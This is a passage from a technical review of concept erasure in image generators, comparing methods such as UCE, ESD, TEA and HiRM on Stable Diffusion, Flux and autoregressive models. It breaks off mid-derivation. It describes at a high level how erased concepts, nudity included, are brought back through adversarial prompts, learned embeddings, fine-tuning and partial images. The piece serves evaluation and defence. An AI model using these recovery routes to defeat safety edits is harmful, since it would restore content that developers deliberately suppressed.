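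UCE and ESD-x leave the self-attention layers unchanged, and the model also stores what things look like in those layers. This evidence doesn't depend on recovery tests. Together with recovery by several different routes, it makes avoidance by far the most likely explanation for these two methods. ESD-u does retrain those layers, so the recovery tests are the only evidence for it, and 31.8 percent with learned embeddings is much less decisive than 71.2 percent.

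Liu and Zhang show that a few hundred fine-tuning updates restore an erased object, but they do not report how many updates the same procedure would need to teach a comparable object to a model never trained on it. If the erased model learned ten times faster, it would be reasonable to infer that much of the concept had survived. If both models took seven minutes, the result would show only that Stable Diffusion learns new objects quickly. The main experiments of Weng and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues also lack a comparison with a model that never had the concept. Lu and colleagues' figures for unrelated concepts cannot replace that comparison, because they measure the damage done by erasure, not how much the probe itself contributes to recovery.

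The most informative baseline would be a copy of Stable Diffusion trained from the start without images of, for example, churches, and given the same tests as the erased models. Its recovery rate would show how much of the concept each test itself supplies, and only recovery above that rate would count as evidence that the concept survived erasure. Retraining Stable Diffusion is expensive, which helps explain why researchers have preferred small models for this purpose. Without such a baseline, a recovery rate of 60 percent doesn't mean that 60 percent of the concept remains, even where the case for avoidance is strong.

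## What text encoders retain: evidence from CLIP, T5 and diffusion transformers

The recovery tests suggest that Stable Diffusion can often still draw what ESD or UCE has erased. This is partly because both methods edit the denoising network and leave the text encoder unchanged. CLIP therefore produces the same vectors as before for "Van Gogh", "the painter of *Starry Night*" and any other phrase it associates with him. Any direction in CLIP's output that represented his style before the edit is still there, but it is uncertain how strongly the edited network responds to it.

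### How far an edit reaches

For UCE, the rank-one correction gives a partial answer. Call it $\Delta W$. Its effect on any text vector $u$ is its effect on the erased vector $c$, scaled by a number $\rho(u)$:

$$\Delta W\,u = \rho(u)\;\Delta W\,c, \qquad \rho(u) = \frac{c^\top M^{-1}u}{c^\top M^{-1}c}$$

with $M$ as in UCE's formula. The number $\rho(u)$ measures how much $u$ overlaps with $c$. At 1, a paraphrase gets the full push away from the concept, and at 0.3 it gets 30 percent of it. UCE controls the vectors on its lists, and it affects all others only through this overlap.

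The overlap $\rho$ can be smaller than cosine similarity suggests. In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), a painter to keep is (0.6, 0.8), and a paraphrase of "Van Gogh" is (0.8, 0.6). The paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the name, but $\rho$ is only 0.35, because the paraphrase also overlaps with the painter whose vector the edit holds in place. Later layers aren't linear, so we can't determine from the algebra whether 35 percent of the shift applied to the name is enough to suppress the style.

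Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a closely related inequality and use it to explain the opposite fault, damage to concepts that should survive. When they erased churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, recognition of nine other objects fell by 15.1 percentage points. It did not fall when they erased English springer spaniels. Their method confines the correction to directions in which no kept vector has a component, so $\Delta W$ maps every kept vector and every linear combination of them to zero. This reduced the average loss in recognition among other objects from 6.7 points to 2.4.

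This precision may be a drawback, because the edit doesn't change the vector for a paraphrase at all if that vector happens to be a combination of kept vectors. The calculation is also less exact for real prompts, since a word's vector depends on its position and the words around it. Zhang and colleagues say this is why their method still slightly degrades kept concepts. Presumably the vector for "Van Gogh" in a full prompt also differs a little from the one the edit was built to target.

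### Editing and reading the encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the text encoder and freezes everything else. It pairs each prompt that contains the concept with "anchor" prompts that describe a similar scene without it. It trains a small network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets of text vectors apart, and trains the encoder to make them indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the vectors for the anchor prompts close to their original values.

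A simple bound motivates the design. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the model draws the concept when given concept prompts, and $R_a$ the same probability for anchor prompts. Then

$$R_c \;\le\; R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $d$ is twice the largest difference in how often any classifier, from a sufficiently rich class, gives a positive answer on the two sets of vectors. If no such classifier can separate the sets, the image network can't treat them differently either. But the bound covers only the distribution of concept prompts that goes into it. An adversarial prompt can fall outside that distribution, so robustness to such prompts has to be shown by experiment.

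Farashah and colleagues used their method, TEA, to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on 250 pairs for about five seconds. Adversarial prompts from three published collections succeeded, on average, 92.58 percent of the time on the unedited model, 43.36 percent after erasure with UCE, 32.62 percent with ESD and 1.14 percent with TEA. TEA also worked on Van Gogh's style. It changed images in that style as much as ESD did (both scored 0.40 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look) and changed images in other artists' styles less (0.18 compared with 0.26).

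They conclude that erasure in the text encoder is more robust against such attacks, but their own table makes this less clear. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoising network, reduced the rate to 3.10 percent, while Safe-CLIP, which fine-tunes the text encoder, left it at 55.96 percent. How a method edits the encoder seems to matter at least as much as whether it does.

One variation aligned only the words that name the concept. The average success rate rose from 1.14 to 11.76 percent, and on one of the three collections from 1.20 to 28.30 percent. This is probably because an encoder mixes information between words at every layer. In "a Van Gogh village at night", the output vectors for "village" and "night" also depend on the painter's name. CLIP passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so the vectors for words before the name aren't affected by it. T5, the other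 common encoder, passes information in both directions, so every word in the prompt can pick up some of the concept.

Farashah and colleagues also trained a linear classifier at each layer of CLIP to separate concept prompts from anchor prompts. The classifier could separate them at every layer of the original encoder. ESD and UCE leave that encoder unchanged, so the result also holds for models erased with those methods. TEA made the two sets harder to separate at every transformer layer, most of all in the last few. I would be cautious about the original encoder's result, though, because many anchor prompts mention clothing and the classifier may have partly detected that.

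Editing the text encoder does not remove the model's ability to generate a concept. TEA deliberately leaves the image network unchanged, so it can still paint like Van Gogh, and anyone with the weights could restore the original encoder. Even with the edited encoder in place, a tester may get around the edit with learned embeddings, as happened with AdvUnlearn.

### Where in CLIP the concept sits

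*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on work by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues, who traced visual attributes to the first self-attention layer of CLIP. Basu's group used this finding to develop Diff-QuickFix (Diff-Q), an erasure method that rewrites one matrix in that layer with a closed-form solution. The new method, HiRM, also changes only the first block of the encoder, but it does so to push the last block's output vectors for the concept towards random directions (HiRM-R) or towards a broader category such as "painting" (HiRM-S).

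HiRM benefits from editing one part of the text encoder while targeting the output of another. When Lee and colleagues instead pushed the first block's own output towards random directions, nudity in images from a set of risky prompts fell from 24.81 percent to 0.75 percent, but the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. With Diff-Q, the figures were 7.09 percent and 0.273. Vectors in the first block apparently contain features that many concepts share, so a crude change there also damages unrelated concepts. By the last block, the encoder has combined those features into something more specific to the concept.

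On a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 objects, HiRM-S suppressed the target in 96.2 percent of cases for both kinds of concept. A classifier still recognised other styles 92.67 percent of the time and other objects 97.77 percent. Diff-Q did about as well on this benchmark, suppressing 96.4 percent of styles and 94.0 percent of objects, so HiRM's advantage over Diff-Q is mostly on nudity.

In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the encoder more directly by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's residual stream, the running vector for each word that every block reads and adds to. The autoencoder reads the output of the eighth block and represents each vector with at most 64 of its 524,288 features. To erase a concept, they list the features that respond most strongly to its name, exclude any that also respond to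 concepts they want to keep, and suppress the rest. The autoencoder then turns the altered features back into a vector for the remaining blocks. They make this change only when the autoencoder's reconstruction error suggests that the concept is present.

After 50 celebrities were erased at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face recogniser found none of them in the model's images but still recognised 100 other celebrities 89.12 percent of the time. After erasure with the ESD-x variant, it recognised those other celebrities 10.39 percent of the time. When 100 artists' styles were erased, the CLIP score for those styles fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for 100 other artists stayed at 29.02.

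These results are slightly biased in the method's favor because the team used the 100 other celebrities and 100 other artists to decide which features to leave alone, and the autoencoder's training data included the names of the people and artists it later erased. A fairer test used 10,000 real user prompts that were not used in training for these experiments. The images changed very little, with an FID of 0.91 relative to the unedited model's, compared with 9.46 for ESD-x. So CLIP seems to represent a famous name with features largely specific to that name. But a paraphrase that avoids the name may not activate the same features, and the celebrity and style tests all used templates containing the name.

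The studies intervene at different places, whether the first block, the eighth or the whole encoder, and all of them suppress the concept in images from ordinary prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the concept being stored in one place. Basu's tracing identifies where a change has a large effect, and a change in the first block affects everything that depends on it. It seems more likely that the concept enters early and that later blocks pass it on while making it more distinct.

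### Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

The diffusion transformers Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are a partial test of whether these findings carry over to other architectures. Both replace the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image vectors attend to each other in the same layers, and both add a T5 encoder to CLIP. But they still refine the whole image over several denoising steps, so results from them don't show what happens when a model generates an image one visual token at a time.

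Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, name three barriers to moving older methods to such models. The first is that the new transformers have no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x or UCE to edit. The second is the T5 text encoder. The third, that an erased concept can reappear in later frames, applies only to video.

There is little evidence on T5. Fan and colleagues searched a vocabulary of over 30,000 words for the nearest neighbours of T5's vector for the single word "nude", and found "lean", "deer" and "girl". Such neighbours are a poor guide for a method that uses word similarity to choose what to erase or preserve. T5's output is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Neither finding shows that T5 lacks a usable direction for a concept in a full prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to the T5 encoder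 and both CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 42.79 percent to 7.49 percent.

In the more revealing experiment, Lee and colleagues put a CLIP encoder edited with HiRM-R into Flux without further training, leaving T5 and the image network unchanged. They did the same with Diff-Q. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, found nudity. Ring-16 and MMA are sets of adversarial prompts, while I2P consists of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

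| | Ring-16 | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 95.79 | 67.90 | 17.80 |
| with Diff-Q | 6.32 | 21.20 | 2.02 |
| with HiRM-R | 0.00 | 8.00 | 0.96 |
| Flux, unedited | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 |
| with Diff-Q | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 |
| with HiRM-R | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 |

The paper sums up HiRM-R's result on Flux as a cut of nearly 50 percent, which is fair for the adversarial prompts, where the cut is about half or a little more. On users' prompts, HiRM-R's cut is only 28 percent, and Diff-Q had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues take Diff-Q's weak result as a sign that HiRM transfers unusually well. But Diff-Q was also weaker than HiRM on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so part of the gap existed before the transfer.

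Edits to CLIP that nearly eliminate nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 leave much of it in Flux. Flux uses CLIP only for a single summary vector and gets its word-by-word description from T5, which was not edited in this experiment. T5 probably still supplies the concept. If so, the residual-direction finding carries over to Flux's architecture, and the second encoder makes erasure harder, because an edit has to deal with every route by which text reaches the image.

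Results from combining edits support this. Applying ESD to Flux's image network left a rate of 41.05 percent on Ring-16, and adding HiRM-R to CLIP lowered it to 12.63 percent. Each edit evidently stopped some prompts that the other let through.

The evidence is mixed on whether editing T5 as well as CLIP gives a much better result. Farashah and colleagues took the CLIP and T5 encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used them in Flux. Measured with NudeNet, the attack success rate fell from 67.90 percent to 12.20 on MMA, but only from 72.15 to 48.10 on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. They inspected images that still counted as failures and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. With a second detector, LlavaGuard, the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 46.84 percent to 16.46.

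The measured nudity rate depends heavily on the detector. In the same set of images that unedited Flux generated for MMA, NudeNet found nudity in 67.90 percent and LlavaGuard in 11.50 percent. NudeNet's results also vary between papers. Lee and colleagues report 25.40 percent for unedited Flux on MMA, with the same detection threshold. Comparisons within one paper are still informative, but rates from different papers can't be compared with each other.

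### Why older methods rank differently on Flux

Zhang and colleagues leave ESD out of their experiments on Flux. ESD works on predicted noise, while Flux predicts a velocity, the direction in which the picture should move, and they call the two incompatible. This is true of ESD's loss as originally written, but the idea carries over easily. Flux's training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$. It follows that $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. The change that a prompt makes to the noise prediction is therefore just $(1-t)$ times the change it makes to the velocity, and ESD's target keeps its form:

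$$v_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

Fan and colleagues use this target in their own method, and both they and Lee and colleagues report results for ESD on Flux.

Zhang and colleagues found that UCE reduced average recognition of ten erased objects on Flux from 90.6 to 23.9 percent, and recognition of the other objects by only 2.2 points. (Their text gives 23.9 as the loss among other objects, but their table shows it is the recognition rate for the erased ones.) Five of the erased objects, including the chain saw and the parachute, disappeared completely, while churches, gas pumps and golf balls still appeared in 63 to 76 percent of images.

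The other two papers tested nudity erasure on Flux and reached nearly opposite conclusions about UCE. The table shows how much nudity remained on I2P prompts and the CLIP score on everyday captions. Lee and colleagues' CLIP scores are multiplied by 100. Fan and colleagues tested two forms of Ablating Concepts, and the table shows the stronger one.

| | Fan: body parts detected | Fan: CLIP score | Lee: images with nudity (%) | Lee: CLIP score |
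|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 605 | 30.87 | 4.49 | 30.8 |
| UCE | 173 | 24.56 | 3.27 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 312 (ESD-u), 506 (ESD-x) | 28.07, 28.44 | 2.93 | 30.7 |
| Ablating Concepts | 344 | 29.05 | 1.83 | 30.2 |

UCE removes the most in Fan and colleagues' paper and the least in Lee and colleagues', although the concept is the same in both. The metrics may explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues count every exposed body part, including armpits and feet, while Lee and colleagues count images. But even without armpits, bellies and feet, UCE is well ahead in Fan's figures, with 58 detections left compared with 107 for ESD-u and 117 for Ablating Concepts.

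The captions are a better clue, because they are unrelated to nudity and both papers score them with CLIP. UCE lowered Flux's CLIP score by six points in one paper and not at all in the other. That gap is too large to come from the choice of captions, so the two groups must have applied different versions of UCE, one much stronger than the other.

It is less certain why the versions differ. The choice of layers is an obvious candidate, since UCE was designed for cross-attention layers that Flux doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the embedding layers of the text encoders, which is a different kind of edit. Lee and colleagues kept UCE's default settings, but trained ESD and Ablating Concepts on modules chosen for an earlier version of EraseAnything++. The strength of the edit and the list of concepts to keep could also cause such a gap, and these three papers don't vary one setting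 at a time.

In other comparisons, the ranking of methods does change with the concept and prompts. Fan and colleagues found that UCE suppressed nudity more than ESD-u, but ESD-u suppressed artists' styles more. ESD-x left most of the nudity on I2P, yet it had the lowest success rate of all the methods they tested against Ring-A-Bell prompts. A claim that one older method beats another on Flux therefore means little without details of the layers, concept and prompts. Flux models erased with each of these methods have also failed recovery tests.

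## Which recovery routes have a counterpart in an autoregressive model

Each way of bringing an erased concept back in Stable Diffusion depends on a particular part of the model. A learned embedding needs an input that accepts arbitrary vectors, and an inverted latent needs a grid of starting noise. We can predict which routes to expect in an autoregressive generator by checking which of these parts it has. These predictions are based on the model's structure rather than on experiments, and they don't estimate how often the concept would come back through a given route.

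### Where the text goes

Autoregressive generators differ in how they process the prompt, so the predictions are not the same for all of them. Infinity, a coarse-to-fine generator, encodes the prompt with a separate Flan-T5 encoder, as LlamaGen does. According to *Infinity* (2024), the transformer predicts the first map from a start token made from the encoded text, and every transformer block also has a cross-attention layer for that text.

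Unlike LlamaGen, Infinity has key and value matrices reserved for text, so one could apply UCE's formula to them. But the start token would still condition the image on the unedited text, much as T5 probably still supplies the concept in Flux after CLIP is edited. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025), which develops an erasure method for coarse-to-fine generators, concludes that methods designed for diffusion do not transfer well to them.

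Emu3, like Janus-Pro and Liquid, processes the prompt in the same transformer that predicts the image. Emu3's transformer learns from sequences that contain both captions and visual tokens. *Emu3* (2024) contrasts this design with diffusion models that rely on an external text encoder.

The table gives the prediction for each route and an experiment that would test it.

| Route | What it needs | LlamaGen, Infinity | Janus-Pro, Emu3, Liquid | Experiment |
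|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | An input that accepts any vector | Present, before or after T5 | Present, among the word embeddings | Fit the same number of vectors on the erased model and on one that never had the concept |
| Residual text direction | Text vectors that still represent the concept | Present if erasure leaves T5 alone | Uncertain, since erasure may alter them | Look for the direction at each layer before and after erasure, then add it back |
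| Starting noise or inverted latent | A noise grid that fixes the picture | Absent; the nearest thing is a supplied beginning of the picture | Absent; same substitute | Compare how the erased and original models complete the same partial picture |
| Image input | Training to generate from a picture | Absent | Varies between models | Supply a picture of the concept and ask for a new scene |
| Brief fine-tuning | Access to the weights | Present | Present | Count the updates needed, and compare with a concept the model never had |

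### Residual directions inside a shared network

The finding about text encoders applies almost unchanged to LlamaGen and Infinity. If erasure retrains only the transformer that predicts the image, T5 keeps whatever direction it had for Van Gogh's style, just as CLIP does after ESD or UCE.

The other three models have no separate encoder that erasure could leave unchanged. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erase concepts from Janus-Pro with *EAR*, a method that mainly retrains the query, key and value matrices of its language model. They argue that combining language understanding with image generation moves the parameters that matter for erasure into this shared network. The same matrices process the words of the prompt, so erasure training can weaken the concept's direction where it originates.

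There is still some reason to expect part of the direction to survive. Wu and colleagues' format for Liquid puts the prompt first, then a marker that opens the image, then the visual tokens. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so the internal vectors at the words "Van Gogh" are the same whether a picture or a written answer follows. If the erased model can still answer written questions about his paintings, these vectors must still distinguish him from other painters. But they might distinguish him by his biography rather than his brushwork, in which case the direction would be of little use for generating images in his style.

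One of Janus-Pro's training results also complicates the claim about where the important parameters are. In the first training stage, Chen and colleagues froze the language model's weights and trained only the adaptors that bring in image features and the small output head that predicts visual tokens. The system could then generate reasonable images from category names, so the language model's vectors for those names were already usable for image generation before its own weights had been trained for it. Later stages retrained the language model too, so this result doesn't show where a concept is stored in the finished system. But an edit restricted to the attention matrices leaves the adaptors and output head unchanged, and these may have learned a lot about how things look.

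EAR started from a failure that looks like a surviving direction. A direct copy of ESD, trained on randomly chosen image patches, suppressed the word "nudity" but not "naked", and also degraded the images. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the language model's richer representation of meaning. The crude training procedure could equally be the cause, so we shouldn't conclude much about better methods from this failure.

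A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier at each layer of Janus-Pro to distinguish prompts with Van Gogh's name from similar prompts without it, as Farashah and colleagues did for CLIP. The text tokens and visual tokens should be tested separately. If the direction the classifier finds remained in the text tokens but disappeared from the visual tokens, erasure would have changed how image generation uses the text while leaving the text's representation in place. Adding the direction back to the visual tokens would then show whether the later layers can still use it to produce Van Gogh's brushwork.

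### How much a few learned tokens can carry

Every generator in the table accepts learned embeddings, and two studies show how well these work in autoregressive models. Both concern personalisation, which means teaching a generator a subject absent from its training data, such as a user's own dog. Neither study used an erased model, but they show what learned embeddings can do when there is no earlier knowledge of the subject to recover. Most of the diffusion recovery tests lack this comparison.

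In *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned a vector for each of 30 subjects in Lumina-mGPT, a token-by-token generator with 7 billion parameters. They used four to six photographs per subject, and put the learned vector in place of [V] in prompts such as "a photo of [V] dog". They scored how closely the results resembled the subject using features from DINO, an image network. Real photographs of the same subject score 0.774 against each other. Pictures generated with the learned vector alone scored 0.601, and then updating the transformer's weights about 70 times raised this to 0.671.

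The vector captured a subject's colour, shape and texture, but not the details that identify it. A generated boot had two tips, and a dog had two bodies. The prompt also contained the word "dog", so these results slightly overstate what the vector contributed. A recovery test for an erased object would have to leave the object's name out of the prompt.

When Sun and colleagues fitted a learned embedding, a single vector of 4,096 numbers, to one picture, the training loss fell a little and then levelled off. The vector evidently could not store even one image. If a single vector brought an erased object back in Lumina-mGPT, most of the object would therefore have to come from the model rather than from the embedding.

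This is less clear when there are more vectors. *Yo'Chameleon* (Nguyen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) personalised Chameleon, Meta's single-transformer model for text and images, using 16 learned tokens for generation and leaving almost all the weights frozen. The table compares learned tokens with fine-tuning. CLIP similarity measures how alike the generated and real pictures are. Face similarity comes from a face recogniser, and a score of 0.4 or higher counts as a good match.

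| Training pictures | Measure | Untrained model | 16 learned tokens | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 of each subject | CLIP similarity | 0.423 | 0.742 | 0.748 |
| 3–5 of each subject | Face similarity | 0.001 | 0.225 | 0.242 |
| 300 or more of each subject | CLIP similarity | 0.423 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| 300 or more of each subject | Face similarity | 0.001 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

Learned tokens came close to fine-tuning in every row of the table, although a longer fine-tuning run on the larger sets reached a CLIP similarity of 0.849. With three to five pictures, neither approach reproduced faces well. With hundreds of pictures, 16 tokens were enough to make the frozen model draw a person absent from its training data, though this experiment covered only one person, one dog and one cat.

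In addition to the small sets, the team trained on about 1,000 pictures of similar-looking subjects. Without those pictures, CLIP similarity was 0.678.

A recovery test that uses sixteen learned tokens could be misleading. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 65,536 numbers, far more than a single learned embedding in Stable Diffusion. If a tester used that many tokens and several hundred photographs of churches, an erased model might produce churches that it had just learned. A test with one or two tokens and a handful of pictures would recover less, but anything it recovered would be better evidence that the concept had survived erasure. The personalisation results don't show exactly how many tokens or pictures are too many, because a particular person's face is harder to convey than the general look of a church.

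Nguyen and colleagues also found that tokens learned for recognising a subject did not work for generating it, and vice versa. Tokens trained on questions about a subject let the model recognise it with an accuracy of 0.784, but pictures generated from them had a CLIP similarity of only 0.120. Tokens trained on pictures gave a CLIP similarity of 0.742 but a recognition accuracy of only 0.108. So a vector that makes a shared model recognise Van Gogh's style may not make it paint in that style, and a tester has to fit the vector on the task being tested. This slightly weakens the worry that any recognition left after erasure will help restore generation, but doesn't remove it, since two different inputs can still activate some of the same features.

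Both studies taught the model people, animals and objects, not styles. We don't know from them how well a learned token would convey brushwork.

### Starting noise and image input

An autoregressive generator gets its randomness from sampling tokens one at a time, or one token map at a time in a coarse-to-fine model, rather than from an initial noise grid. A tester could choose the random draws to produce a particular picture, but that amounts to dictating the picture's tokens. The image decoder would then turn those tokens into pixels without any contribution from the transformer, so the tester would learn nothing about erasure. Using an inverted latent in Stable Diffusion has a milder form of the same problem.

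Supplying only the top rows of a picture and letting the erased model continue is more informative. This resembles Lu and colleagues' test, in which an erased diffusion model finished a picture that the original model had begun. There is some evidence that a partial picture constrains an autoregressive model less tightly than an inverted latent constrains Stable Diffusion. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) observed in *Obliviate* that an unerased model tends to drift towards neutral content when the prompt is empty, even if the visual tokens already contain early parts of an unwanted concept. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, an inverted latent with an empty prompt usually brought the object back.

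If an erased model fails to complete a picture of a church, that may be very weak evidence that the concept is gone, because the original model might also have failed without a prompt. The original's completion rate has to be measured first. Styles could well behave differently from objects in this test, since Van Gogh's brushwork is visible in every row of the supplied part of the image, while the top of a church picture may be mostly sky.

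For Infinity, the tester would supply the first few maps. These may show the layout of the village but not the brushstrokes. Infinity's training also adds random errors to earlier maps so that the transformer learns to correct them at later scales. After erasure, Infinity might correct parts of the supplied maps as if they were errors.

Changing how an autoregressive model samples tokens is a simpler counterpart to the noise that Lu and colleagues added between denoising steps. Sun and colleagues restrict Lumina-mGPT to the 2,000 most likely visual tokens at each position. If erasure pushes a concept's tokens just below such a cut-off, the concept disappears from the output even though the model still gives those tokens some probability. Letting the model choose among more tokens would be an easy recovery test that adds no information about the concept.

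Image input could offer more scope for recovering an erased concept in some autoregressive models than in Stable Diffusion. LlamaGen and Infinity generate from text and do not accept a reference picture. Janus-Pro accepts pictures, but Chen and colleagues describe this input only for answering questions about the pictures. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that Emu3's successor can edit images and generate them from mixed inputs, so a user can include a picture in the request.

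A model that accepts pictures in its prompt can't necessarily use them. When Nguyen and colleagues put one reference picture in Chameleon's prompt, CLIP similarity over their 40 subjects rose only from 0.425 to 0.487. Several pictures raised it to 0.589, while learned tokens reached 0.783. A model trained for image editing would probably do better, but the picture itself would then supply much of what the test is meant to detect. If an erased Emu3.5 were given *Starry Night* and asked for a harbour in the same style, success might show only that the model is good at copying textures. Repeating the request with the work of a painter absent from its training data would show how much copying alone can do.

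### Fine-tuning and a missing baseline

Anyone with an autoregressive model's weights can fine-tune it, so this route is available for all five models in the table. The personalisation results suggest that a concept's return after fine-tuning will be hard to interpret. After learning the vector, Sun and colleagues needed only about 70 updates, or two minutes on one H100 graphics card, to teach Lumina-mGPT a new subject. If an erased concept came back after a few hundred updates, as in Liu and Zhang's experiments on Stable Diffusion, the model might therefore have learned it afresh.

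Fine-tuning may also change the same parts of the model that erasure does. Sun and colleagues report retraining 1,610.6 million parameters, which is exactly the size of the query, key and value matrices in 32 layers of width 4,096. EAR mainly retrains the corresponding matrices in Janus-Pro. Training only 3.2 million parameters still raised the DINO score from 0.601 to 0.630.

The two groups disagree about the side effects of fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues saw no loss of variety when they asked the fine-tuned model for other dogs, and concluded that autoregressive models preserve their earlier knowledge well. Nguyen and colleagues found severe damage. After fine-tuning, Chameleon's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.52 to about 0.20, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. With learned tokens instead, the score stayed at 0.51. The groups probably disagree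 because they measured different abilities, since a model can keep drawing varied dogs while losing its ability to answer questions. A test that uses fine-tuning to recover a concept should therefore also report damage to the model's other abilities.

Chameleon is a loosely related example. It was released without the ability to generate images, and Nguyen and colleagues used a version called Anole, whose developers had recovered that ability by fine-tuning on image data. The missing ability was image generation as a whole, not one concept, and no one had applied concept erasure. Still, the example shows that a model that can't produce an output when published may be able to learn or relearn it quickly.

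LlamaGen may provide the baseline that Stable Diffusion lacks without requiring much compute. Sun and colleagues trained a text-to-image version of LlamaGen and others that generate images from category labels, using the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The smallest label-based version has 111 million parameters. ImageNet's categories include churches, parachutes and golf balls, so a researcher could train one copy on everything and another without churches, then erase churches from the first. Applying the same embedding learning and fine-tuning to both copies would show how much a model learns about churches from each test. The label-based versions have no text encoder, so the experiment couldn't test paraphrases or residual text directions.

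### What an exact likelihood adds

Once an encoder has turned a picture into $N$ visual tokens, a token-by-token autoregressive model can also give the exact log-probability of that sequence. The transformer computes every token's log-probability in one pass, and their sum is the total. This is harder to get from a diffusion model, whose usual training objective gives only a bound on the picture's likelihood.

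Suppose that erasure lowers the log-probability of Van Gogh pictures in Janus-Pro by 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 24 by 24, or 576, tokens. Each token's probability falls by about 5 percent, for instance from 0.200 to 0.190, which is hardly noticeable. For the whole sequence the loss adds up to

$$576 \times 0.05 = 28.8 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{28.8} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{12}$$

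The picture therefore becomes about three trillion times less likely. If every picture in Van Gogh's style became less likely by the same factor, the detection rate would in practice be zero. Yet the model would still be almost as good at predicting the next piece of a Van Gogh from the pieces already there. The effect is as if the model had a 5 percent chance of leaving the style at each step and never returned to it. A very low output frequency is therefore compatible with avoidance.

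Guidance further widens the gap between what the model outputs and what it is able to generate, because the system samples from logits that exaggerate the prompt's effect. Sun and colleagues used a guidance strength of 4 for Lumina-mGPT. At that strength, if the unprompted prediction stays the same, a drop of 0.05 nats in the prompted prediction becomes a drop of 0.2 nats before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

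The style would become rarer by a smaller factor than any exact sequence in the example, because a picture with a few unexpected tokens can still look like a Van Gogh. Shakibania and colleagues also point out that many visual tokens are nearly interchangeable. An edit that moves probability from one token to a lookalike will make the original sequence less likely without changing what anyone sees. A fall in likelihood is therefore not enough evidence that a concept has gone, and neither is a fall in output frequency.

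Likelihood could still work as an audit measure if the auditor compares the right cases. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased ones. The average loss per token is

$$d(x, c) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\log p_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \log p_{\theta}(x \mid c)\Big]$$

An auditor would compute $d$ for real Van Gogh paintings, once with his name in the prompt and once with a neutral caption such as "a painting of a village at night". If erasure only diverts the name, $d$ should be high with the name and close to zero with the neutral caption. If it has removed the style, $d$ should be high with both. Computing $d$ for works by other painters would show whether a high value is specific to Van Gogh or reflects general damage. A model might predict the later rows of a painting well by continuing the brushwork in the earlier tokens, so the auditor would also need a model never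 trained on Van Gogh, as with the other tests.

This measure requires access to the model's token probabilities, but it doesn't require an image classifier or waiting for rare outputs. Avoiding a classifier is an advantage because NudeNet and LlavaGuard disagreed so much about the same pictures. The measure works best per token, because totals depend on sequence length. Emu3 uses 4,096 tokens for a 512 by 512 pixel image, so the same drop of 0.05 nats per token would make a picture about $10^{89}$ times less likely.

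Infinity's likelihood is also exact, since it is the product of the probabilities of successive maps. In a hybrid generator such as BLIP3-o, the auditor would again have only a bound on the likelihood for the diffusion component, which does most of the image generation.

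## Erasure experiments on token-by-token generators

Three studies have erased concepts from token-by-token generators. EAR (June 2025) was developed on Janus-Pro, VCE (September 2025) on LlamaGen, and Obliviate (June 2026) on Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen, a version of Emu3 specialised for making images. All three aim to make erasure work on such models, and they mostly measure whether prompts still produce the concept. They therefore provide good evidence on whether ESD's training objective works on these models, but much weaker evidence on whether a concept remains in the model after erasure.

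### ESD with token probabilities

Because they use guidance, token-by-token generators already compute the two predictions that ESD needs, with and without the concept's name. According to *Janus* (2024), which introduced the predecessor of Janus-Pro, that model combines them with the same formula as LlamaGen, at a default strength of 5. In Obliviate, Shakibania and colleagues reverse the sign of the guidance term, as ESD does. Write $\hat{x}_{<k}$ for the visual tokens before position $k$ in a picture that the original model generated from the concept prompt $c$, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, and $z$ for the logits. The target is

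$$z_{\text{target}}^{(k)} = z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big]$$

The softmax turns these logits into probabilities. With Bayes' rule, the result simplifies to

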